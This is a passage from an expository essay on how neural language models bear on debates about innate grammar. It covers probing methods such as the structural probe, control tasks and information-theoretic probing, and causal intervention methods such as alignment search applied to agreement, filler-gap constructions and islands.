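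Current networks can recall long stretches of text perfectly. Limiting that memory might strengthen their preference for locality, which would support a hypothesis linking network memory to human memory. Kallini and Potts hope that a successful enough network could eventually help classify languages not known to be humanly possible or impossible.

The program makes sensible use of mixed results, but that last step could be circular. If researchers adjust a network until its results match their list of impossible languages, any mistakes in the list will carry over to its results on a new language. A match with evidence not used in the adjustment, such as how quickly people learn new artificial rules, would be more convincing.

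### What the results would imply about innate grammar

If networks learned counting rules as easily as comparable phrase-based rules, their learning biases could not explain why human languages lack counting rules. Candidate explanations would include an innate bias in children, limits on memory, and the demands of communication. Such a finding would strengthen the nativist argument from what languages have in common.

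The same result would help empiricists in the dispute about children's input. The argument from success requires a network that lacks the disputed bias, and if a network learned both kinds of rule equally easily, that would be evidence that it has no bias toward phrases. If that network also learned the rule for English questions from as much speech as a child hears, the speech must have contained enough evidence for the rule. Chomsky's premise 3 would therefore count against networks as explanations of why languages are alike but make their successes with English more informative.

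If networks learned phrase-based rules more easily, a preference that nativists attribute to innate grammar could arise in a learner whose designers built in no grammatical rules. That would weaken the case for a language-specific endowment based on the properties that languages share, which Wilcox and colleagues regard as the best remaining evidence for it. Children's preference might still have a different source from the networks'. The networks' preference would also have to appear in a test like Hunter's, since nativists do not need Universal Grammar to explain why nobody speaks randomly shuffled English.

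A difference in ease of learning would also have to be large enough to explain the facts. Ziv and colleagues note that small differences can grow as each generation learns from the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each generation 1 percent of languages with a counting rule lose it, while 0.01 percent of the others gain one. The share of languages with such a rule would settle at

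0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1 percent

In this example, about 70 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would have a counting rule, but linguists know of none that does. Nativists can explain a complete absence by supposing that children never develop such a rule. Empiricists who appeal to a soft bias would need it to make new counting rules much rarer than in this example, or would need some other pressure against such rules.

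## Probing: what can be decoded from a network's internal states

All the experiments described so far evaluate a network by the probabilities it outputs, which don't show how the network arrived at them. A network could give *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet" because it groups words into phrases, or because it uses a shortcut that the researchers overlooked. Probing is an attempt to find out by examining the network's internal states between input and output.

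### Vectors and probes

A network's internal states are vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The network turns each word (or word piece) into a vector, and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A word has the same vector in every sentence at the bottom, but higher up the vector also depends on the context, so *love* has different vectors in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love".

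Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they reflect the fact that *love* is a subject in one sentence and an object in the other. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict such facts:

1. Collect sentences in which linguists have labeled a property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Run the sentences through the network and record the vectors at one layer, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
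3. Train the probe to predict each word's label from its vector.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. For each possible label, it multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, then chooses the label with the highest total. More complex probes are small neural networks. If a probe is accurate on new sentences, the property is decodable from the vectors. As Millière notes, the idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers train similar models to infer what a person is perceiving or doing from their brain activity.

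### The structural probe

Part of speech is a property of single words, but the dispute about innate grammar concerns how words combine into larger structures. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's vectors encode a sentence's whole dependency tree, in which every word except the main one attaches to another word. In "The boy who sings left", the main word is *left*. *Boy* attaches to *left*, *sings* attaches to *boy*, and *who* attaches to *sings*. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Although *sings* and *left* are neighbors in the sentence, they are two links apart in the tree.

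Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that a single linear transformation of the vectors makes the squared distance between any two words match their tree distance. The squared distance is

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of words i and j, and B is a matrix, the only thing the probe learns. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between the squared distance and the tree distance, over all pairs of words in the training sentences.

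Squared distances suit trees. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words k links apart have a squared distance of k, by Pythagoras's theorem.

To recover a tree from the distances, the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree. In effect, they link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. With invented distances for the example (leaving out *the*):

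| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| who – sings | 1 | 0.9 |
| boy – left | 1 | 1.1 |
| boy – sings | 1 | 1.2 |
| boy – who | 2 | 1.8 |
| sings – left | 2 | 1.9 |
| who – left | 3 | 2.7 |

The first three links connect all four words and match the correct tree. If the squared distance between *sings* and *left* were 1.0 instead of 1.9, the procedure would link those two instead of *boy* and *sings*, so only two of the three links would be correct. A probe is usually scored by the percentage of correct links.

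A companion probe finds the main word of the sentence, by making the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree. Hewitt and Manning applied both probes to ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a masked transformer. These are some of their results on newspaper sentences:

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Main word found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
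| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most useful baseline. It has the same size as ELMo's first layer and starts from the same word vectors, but its weights are random, so it mixes in information from other words without having learned how English uses context. Most of its trees were simple variations on linking each word to the next. ELMo scored 17 points higher than this baseline, and that gain must come from training.

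The structure was also compact. The probe recovered the trees almost as well when the transformed vectors were restricted to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of as many as 1,024. Hewitt and Manning accept that a more powerful probe would almost certainly recover more of each tree, but they chose a weak one to test a strict claim about how the network arranges its vectors.

### What newer probes add

The structural probe uses distances between words, which have no direction, so it cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement about direction. In its Polar Probe, the line from one linked word to the other should point the same way for all links of one type, such as verb to subject, and at right angles to links of other types.

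They measured how well the directions separated the types of link, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Polar Probe scored 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.80 for the network's untransformed vectors. A Polar Probe trained on a network with random weights scored 0.50.

A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets the words, the direction and the type right. By this measure the probe scored 70.2 percent on BERT, 62.9 percent on Llama 2 and 60.6 percent on Mistral. BERT probably scored higher partly because it reads the text on both sides of a word. Llama 2 and Mistral predict the next word, so their vector for *boy* in "The boy who sings left" cannot reflect the later word *left*.

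Average scores on ordinary text can hide systematic errors, so Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues generated 80,000 controlled sentences for *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link *moves* to *cat* as well as to *mouse*. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. In sentences with several nested clauses, the probes did best on the innermost subject and verb, which are the most deeply embedded but also next to each other.

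The probes therefore depend heavily on word order, which weakens them as evidence that networks represent hierarchy. This dependence may come from the probes themselves, because most links in their training sentences connect neighboring words, and a probe can do well by favoring neighbors. The probes also made different mistakes from the networks. When the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", networks tend to predict the verb more confidently, but the probes were more likely to attach it to the wrong noun. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks hierarchical structure.

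### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A high score can also mislead, because researchers train the probe on labeled examples and the probe may learn the task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognizes the word *walk* in a vector and has memorized that *walk* is a verb. Its correct answer would not show whether the network represents verbs.

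Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

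Their results for ELMo's first layer included:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large neural network was nearly as good at random labels. It scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking it barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. On a second task, identifying which word each word attaches to, the large network scored 92.3 percent with the real trees and 93.0 percent with a random rule. A simpler probe scored 89.0 and 82.4 percent. Restricting a probe's complexity is therefore a partial remedy, although on this task it also reduced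 accuracy somewhat.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than from its second (96.6), and almost as accurately from an untrained layer (96.3). But selectivity was highest for the second layer (31.4), followed by the first (26.0) and the untrained layer (20.6). The probe had more trouble recognizing individual words from the second layer, so it must have relied more on other information to identify their parts of speech.

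This comparison also shows that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, which is a weakness in the measure. With the same kind of probe, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 75.7 percent for the untrained layer and 65.2 percent for the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a different probing method, which scored 74.48 percent on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that score made it the least selective method in that paper's comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

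Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the internal states of models during step-by-step reasoning. The likely shortcut there was a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so the probes had found more than position.

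### Whether a network's vectors can contain more syntax than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation R contains about a linguistic label T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. Processing cannot create information, and the network computes R from the sentence S, so

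I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The vectors therefore contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does. They also contain no less, because different sentences almost certainly produce different vectors, so one could in principle work out the sentence from its vectors.

The proof applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, provided that different sentences still produce different vectors. The claim that a network's vectors "contain syntactic information" is therefore true even of networks that have learned nothing, so it cannot be evidence that a network has acquired grammar.

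Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. A probe's errors can only make the estimate of I(T; R) too low, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the vectors. They add that control tasks penalize memorization, which they consider an important part of knowing a language.

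The argument is sound if the question is how much information the vectors contain, but probing is more useful for finding out how accessible that information is. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Accessibility matters in a network because the later layers can do only a limited amount of computation. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this and recommend that researchers work on defining "ease of extraction", which a simple probe roughly tests.

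Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a more precise measure. Suppose that two people both have the vectors, and one has to send the other all the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a probe, followed by whatever the receiver still needs to get every label right:

description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

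If 45 labels are equally common, sending 10,000 of them without a probe takes about 55,000 bits, since log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally accurate probes each leave 2,000 bits to send. One uses a simple rule that takes 5,000 bits to describe, and the other contains a memorized word list that takes 40,000. The totals are 7,000 and 42,000 bits, even though the probes have the same accuracy.

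This sum has the same form as the one Katzir uses to compare theories, with the probe in place of the theory. Voita and Titov tested their method with a type of probe that had done badly on selectivity, and argue that the method does not need the careful tuning that selective probes do. The result still depends on how the sender encodes a probe. A property that has a short description in that code may not be easy for the rest of the network to use.

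### Whether word identity or meaning stands in for syntax

Many words nearly always have the same grammatical role, so a probe can often get the right answer without information about the rest of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues measured this by comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In one task, the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject. In English, uncertainty about the relation fell from 4.48 bits per link to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. On the easier task of naming parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

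They describe BERT's advantage on English relations as 12 percent (0.55 of 4.48 bits). This understates the contribution of context, because BERT removed more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that fastText had left. In Turkish, however, BERT reduced the remaining uncertainty only from 1.17 to 1.12 bits.

These figures are for links that the researchers had already identified. Word vectors without context do badly at finding links, scoring 26.8 percent in Hewitt and Manning's study. Word identity is therefore a greater problem for probes that label words or links than for probes that reconstruct trees.

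A tree probe could still use meaning as a clue. In "The chef who visited the farm cooked dinner", it could link *chef* to *cooked* because chefs cook. In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes on nonsense sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which keep English grammar but remove such clues. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite the result as evidence that probes that succeed on ordinary sentences can fail to generalize to nonsense.

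Their own 2025 experiments seem to conflict with this, because the surprisal of the linked words had little effect on the probes' accuracy. But even when a familiar word appears in an unexpected place, its vector can reflect how English speakers normally use it, while an invented word has no normal use to reflect. A probe could therefore handle surprising sentences well while relying on what the network has learned about individual words.

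One precaution is to subtract each word's context-free vector from its vector at the layer being probed, as Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* before training their probes. The subtraction reduces the influence of a word's own meaning, but it does not remove combined meanings of several words, which the higher layers may also have formed.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

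Even if a probe passes all these tests and a sentence's structure is easy to decode from the vectors, the network might not use that structure when it predicts the next word. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues asked whether a probe's accuracy implies that the information matters for the network's task.

If probes find structure that the network uses, networks with better probe scores should also do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 networks with up to 8 billion weights. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each network and compared the probes' scores with the network's accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and the other two probes' scores accounted for no more.

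The syntax probes' scores were significantly related to accuracy on only one of the 13 phenomena in BLiMP, anaphor agreement, which covers words like *himself*. Even that may be a coincidence, because Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on similarities in word meaning, and its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should have been unrelated.

The comparison between networks is a fairly weak test, because many of the networks had similar BLiMP scores and there was little variation to explain. The results for individual sentences are more informative. For four difficult sets of minimal pairs, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between subject and verb, and checked whether the probe found it in the sentences where the network chose correctly. For most networks, the probe and the network were both right or both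 wrong only 40 to 60 percent of the time in three of the four sets. For comparison, if each were right 60 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of cases.

The mismatch shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing what a network does with sentences. It does not prove that the networks do not use syntactic structure, because the probes make errors, especially when words are far apart, and networks can pass some BLiMP pairs with the help of common word sequences.

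A more direct approach is to delete the information and see whether the network gets worse. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) call this amnesic probing. In the simplest case, a linear probe detects a property by measuring how far a vector h extends in one direction, w. Subtracting that part of the vector removes what the probe detects:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (2, 1). Then w · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w · h′ = 0, as it would be for any h, so the probe can no longer distinguish one state from another. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers may have to train new probes and repeat the step until none succeeds.

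Millière reports that Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a network's internal states and found that a property could be easy to decode even when removing it had no major effect on the network's performance. Decoding a property therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Deletion can also damage other information that lies in the same direction, so many researchers prefer to change a property's value rather than erase it.

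### Whether a probe can support one theory of grammar over another

Probes learn from labels that depend on a linguistic theory. Hewitt and Manning used dependency trees, which represent grammar as links between words, while many linguists in Chomsky's tradition describe sentences with constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. Treating the success of a probe trained on dependency trees as evidence that dependency grammar is correct would be circular.

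The two kinds of tree give different descriptions of even a simple sentence like "Lions devoured gazelles". In a dependency tree, *lions* and *gazelles* both attach directly to *devoured*. In a constituency tree, *devoured gazelles* is a phrase, which combines with *lions* to form the sentence. Counting the steps between words in each tree gives:

| Pair | Dependency tree | Constituency tree |
|---|---|---|
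| devoured – gazelles | 1 | 2 |
| devoured – lions | 1 | 3 |

Constituency grammar implies that the verb is closer to its object than to its subject, while dependency grammar treats the two as equally close. A structural probe is trained to find a transformation of the network's vectors that makes these distances equal if the training data are dependency trees, or unequal if they are constituency trees. Both kinds of probe could do well on the same network, because the vectors have many dimensions and each probe can use different ones.

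The two kinds of label are not independent either. Hewitt and Liang obtained their dependency trees by converting constituency trees with fixed rules. If D is the dependency tree that such rules produce from a constituency tree C, then the inequality that Pimentel and colleagues used implies

I(C; R) ≥ I(D; R)

Any information in the vectors R about the dependency tree is also information about the constituency tree. A successful dependency probe therefore cannot be evidence against constituency grammar.

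Researchers could train one probe for each theory and compare the scores, but these would partly reflect how easy each theory's trees are to guess. A smaller disagreement, over which word is the head of a phrase such as "the old dog", illustrates the problem. The head is the word that links the phrase to the rest of the sentence. Some linguists say it is the noun, and others say it is *the*. In "The old dog barks", the noun analysis links *dog* to *barks*, the next word, while the other analysis links *the* to *barks*, three words away. The remaining two links are the same in both. Probes do worse on longer links, so the noun analysis would probably score higher whatever the network had learned.

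Hewitt and Manning argue that measuring distances helps to avoid such arbitrary choices, because a network can differ from the labels on details and still match the overall structure. This is reasonable for the general claim that networks encode something like a syntax tree, but it makes the probe unsuited to deciding between theories that differ in the details.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could test which linguistic theory best describes networks' representations by probing phrase-structure formalisms as well. They also note that probes trained on known trees are poorly suited to discovering unexpected structure. Methods without a trained probe partly solve this problem. Millière describes studies that examined a transformer's attention weights directly and found individual heads that track relations such as the one between a verb and its object. No theory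 shaped those weights, but the researchers still used a theory's labels to decide which patterns to look for.

A fairer test would train a probe only on structure that both theories accept, then use it on cases where they disagree. For example, researchers could train a probe without giving it any distances between verbs and their subjects or objects, then use it to measure those distances in new sentences. If verbs were consistently closer to their objects than to their subjects, and the difference did not appear in an untrained network and could not be explained by word order, that would favor constituency as a description of what the network had learned. Applying that conclusion to speakers would require evidence that people represent sentences in a similar way.

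## Changing internal states to test what the network uses

To change a property's value inside a network, researchers usually copy the value from another sentence. They call this an interchange intervention. For subject-verb agreement, it works like this:

1. Run the network on "The keys to the cabinet" (the source) and save one internal state, such as the middle-layer vector for *cabinet*.
2. Run the network on "The key to the cabinet" (the base), but replace the vector at the same layer and word with the saved one.
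3. Let the later layers finish their computation, and compare the probabilities of *is* and *are*.

The two inputs differ only in the number of the subject. If the swap makes *are* more probable, the vector for *cabinet* carried information about that number and the later layers used it, whereas a probe can show only that the information is present.

The choice of layer matters because some swaps are bound to succeed. At the bottom of the network, replacing the vector for *key* with the vector for *keys* is equivalent to changing the word in the sentence. At the top, the prediction depends only on the last word's vector, so replacing that vector replaces the prediction. Swaps at the layers in between show how the information moves through the network.

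Researchers usually score a swap by how far it shifts the odds:

score = log [P(*is*) / P(*are*)] before + log [P(*are*) / P(*is*)] after

Suppose the network gives *is* 20 times the probability of *are* before the swap, and *are* 6 times the probability of *is* afterward. With natural logarithms, the score is 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8. If *is* were still twice as probable as *are* after the swap, the score would be 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3, so a positive score does not mean that the swap changed which verb is more probable.

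In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied a related method to agreement. They found two mechanisms, depending on the sentence's structure. A network can therefore get agreement right without having a single rule for it.

### Causal abstraction and alignment search

Interventions can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network follows. For subject-verb agreement, one algorithm stores whether the subject is singular or plural and picks the verb that matches. A rival algorithm does the same with the nearest noun. Suppose we copy the stored value from the network's run on "The key to the cabinets" into its run on "The key to the cabinet". This should make no difference if the network tracks the subject, but it should change *is* to *are* if the network tracks the nearest noun.

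An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a part of the network's internal states, and changing that part has the same effect as changing its variable. In practice, researchers make many such changes and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The hard part is finding where the network stores a variable, which is seldom in a single number of a vector. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, assumes that the variable lies along some direction **a** and uses training to find it. With **b** and **s** as the base and source vectors, and **a** of length 1, the new state is

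**h**′ = **b** + (**a** · **s** − **a** · **b**) **a**

For example, let **a** = (0.6, 0.8), **b** = (2, 1) and **s** = (−1, 2). Then **a** · **b** = 2 and **a** · **s** = 1, so **h**′ = (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). The new state has the source's value of 1 along **a** and is the same as the base at right angles to **a**. Training adjusts only **a**, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network give the source's continuation after the swap.

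### Shared structure across filler-gap constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used alignment search to test whether networks handle questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap constructions in the same way, as linguists' grouping of them suggests. They wrote templates for seven constructions, with the expected continuation shown here in parentheses. The last column gives the number of examples of each that they found in 16,622 sentences from the web.

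| Construction | With filler | Without filler | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
| Question after *know* | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308, with *wonder* |
| Question after *wonder* | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | see above |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
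| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

They used three transformers from the openly documented Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and got similar results with all three. At every layer, and at each position from the filler onward, they trained a direction to make the network continue one version of a sentence as if it were the other.

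If a network handles the constructions in the same way, a direction trained on six of them should also work on the seventh. To check that any transfer was specific to fillers and gaps, Boguraev and colleagues tested the directions on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs with and without objects, such as *liked* and *ran*, so the network had to choose between a period and *him* for reasons unrelated to fillers. In one-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the construction left out of training than on either control, at every position, so they had captured more than a general tendency to end the sentence.

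The directions were also sensitive to whether the filler is a person or a thing, which linguists do not usually consider part of this dependency. At the verb, where scores averaged about 9, the score was about 4.3 points higher when the fillers in the training and test sentences matched in this way. Including the tested construction in the training set raised the score by only about 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect of matching fillers to one in people, who reuse a recent sentence structure more readily when the words are the same too. But changing a person to a thing also changes *who* to *what* and *him* to *it*, so the directions may be partly tied to particular words.

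When they trained directions on one construction at a time, rare constructions tended to benefit from transfer, and frequent ones tended, more weakly, to supply it. They suggest that a network encounters frequent constructions often enough to develop a robust way of processing them, which it then reuses for similar, rarer ones. The exceptions were topicalization, which is rare but benefited little, and relative clauses, which are the most frequent construction but supplied little. Both are grammatically unlike most of the others, and similarity did predict transfer, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity with much confidence.

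Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences was weaker. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the directions found in one-clause sentences worked up to *nurse*, when nothing yet showed that a second clause was coming. They largely stopped working at *said* and worked again by *liked*. This is some evidence against the view that the network has learned a single rule, since the link between filler and gap is supposed to be the same however many clauses separate them.

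These results support the linguists' grouping of the seven constructions, because a learner with no built-in grammar arrived at much the same one. The results seem to conflict with those of Howitt and colleagues, who concluded that a network learns each construction separately. But their network was a much smaller LSTM trained on 90 million words, and they used a different method, so any of these differences could explain the conflict.

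### Smaller training texts and individual components

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment with questions and topicalization on a small GPT-2 trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. For directions trained and tested on questions, the score rose from about 0.8 after 1 million words to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. At that point, directions trained on topicalization scored 7.8 on questions, while those trained on questions scored 6.2 on topicalization. This is the opposite of what we would expect from frequency, though the difference disappeared with more training.

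Children show signs of linking fillers to gaps at 18 months, long before they have heard 100 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that children need language-specific biases as well as statistical learning. Their inference assumes that one network design is the best possible general-purpose learner, and that assumption is the weak point of any argument from a network's failure. The scores are also hard to compare across stages of training, because they depend on how much more probability the network gives to the right continuation than to the wrong one. If that ratio were only 4.5 to 1 in both sentences, a swap that exchanged the network's predictions perfectly would score just 3. A low score after 10 million words could therefore reflect small differences in probability rather than the lack of a shared mechanism.

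Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching, which swaps the complete output of individual components and doesn't require training a direction. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the same few attention heads, three in particular, carried information about the filler to the verb across the seven filler-gap constructions. When they amplified those three heads, the model generally did as well or better on BLiMP's filler-gap tests, including kinds of gap they had not used to find the heads. It also improved on agreement across an intervening phrase or clause, but not noticeably on islands. The heads may therefore help with distant grammatical links in general.

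The words *any* and *ever* gave a different result. English allows them only in certain contexts, such as after *no*, after *if* and in questions. Linguists have tried to explain all these contexts with a single principle, but Kumon and Yanaka found that different components mattered in different contexts.

They also tested alignment search on new vocabulary in a new template, and the directions it found did not generalize. Activation patching gave consistent results on both sets of sentences. The failure to generalize is a good reason to distrust the details of any single alignment search. Boguraev and colleagues' main finding is more secure, because a method that involves no training also supports a shared filler-gap mechanism.

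### How a network blocks an island

People tend to reject "I know what she hates art and loves" but accept "I know what she looked down and saw". In both, the filler *what* belongs to a gap in only one of two verb phrases joined by *and*. This is supposed to make an island, a structure that blocks the link between filler and gap. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 language models with 442 people's ratings of such sentences. The more acceptable people found a sentence, the more strongly the models linked its filler to its gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

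In three of the models, they then trained directions on ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the sentences with *and*. The directions had more effect in sentences where the model linked the filler to the gap more strongly. The models therefore seem to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences and to block it to varying degrees. This fits the view that islands are soft constraints better than the view that a structure either is an island or is not.

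Boguraev and Mahowald also trained a direction to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable examples, and used it to sort 100,000 passages from old books. At the acceptable end, *and* tended to join parts of one event, as in "crept up and stolen". At the other end, it tended to join items in a list, as in "meat and bread". They propose that *and* has two subtly different meanings, only one of which allows a gap.

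This is a new hypothesis that linguists could test on people, but the evidence for it is still thin. The examples also differ in their verbs, and a simple classifier given only the average word vector of the first verb phrase separated all 16 training examples. The direction may therefore track that phrase rather than the meaning of *and*.

### Grammatical concepts shared across languages

If general-purpose learners reuse the same internal mechanisms for different languages, we may need innate grammar less to explain similarities between languages. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms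 in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) object that such methods also find interpretable features in untrained networks and give results that vary between training runs.

They instead used alignment search on four models and fifteen languages. They trained a direction in one language, for example to switch between "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and applied it to the equivalent sentences in another. The direction usually had some effect there too, as did directions trained for filler-gap dependencies and for the choice between *he* and *she*. The effects were significantly greater than in control tests, such as one that paired the same contexts with arbitrary words like *dog* and *run*.

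Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Such languages also tend to have related words and share word pieces, and the study could not separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary. Shared word pieces cannot fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

The results show that one network can use the same mechanisms for several languages. But the network has to fit all its languages into one set of weights, which may itself encourage sharing. The results do not show that networks trained on each language separately would develop the same mechanisms. Evidence of that would be more relevant to why unrelated languages are alike.

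### Interventions that create the effect they measure

A trained direction can change a network's output without reflecting how the network normally works. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, x and y. The value of x is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but the later layers don't use it. The value of y is 0 for every sentence in the experiment, but raising it would make the network more likely to produce *are*.

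Neither number plays any part in how this network handles agreement. But alignment search could still settle on the direction halfway between them, **a** = (0.71, 0.71). With a singular base (−1, 0) and a plural source (1, 0), the formula gives

**h**′ = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The swap raises y from 0 to 1 and makes *are* more probable, but it does so by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network processes real sentences. Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions.

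In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this definition is too broad, because even good explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the examples that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and tested its directions. Even if the definition is too broad, the earlier example shows that a successful swap is not enough to establish what the network uses. One check is to copy the whole source state as well. In the example, copying (1, 0) would leave y at 0 and change nothing, so an effect that appears only with the trained direction is suspicious. Kumon and Yanaka's swaps of complete outputs avoid this particular problem.

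A more general problem concerns how flexible the search should be. Alignment search normally looks for directions, or for other linear transformations of the vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes empty. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm that solves the same task counts as a causal abstraction of it. The main assumptions are that:

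- different inputs produce different internal states at every layer
- every possible output is reachable from every layer
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables

The reason resembles an argument about probes that Pimentel, also an author of this paper, made with colleagues. If every input has its own internal state, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and select a new state that leads to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

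Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads a short text that introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and stops just as Kristi is giving something to someone. The model has to continue with *Juana*. Using a flexible mapping, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear mappings did not match the algorithm to these random models as well, and their success more closely followed the model's progress during training.

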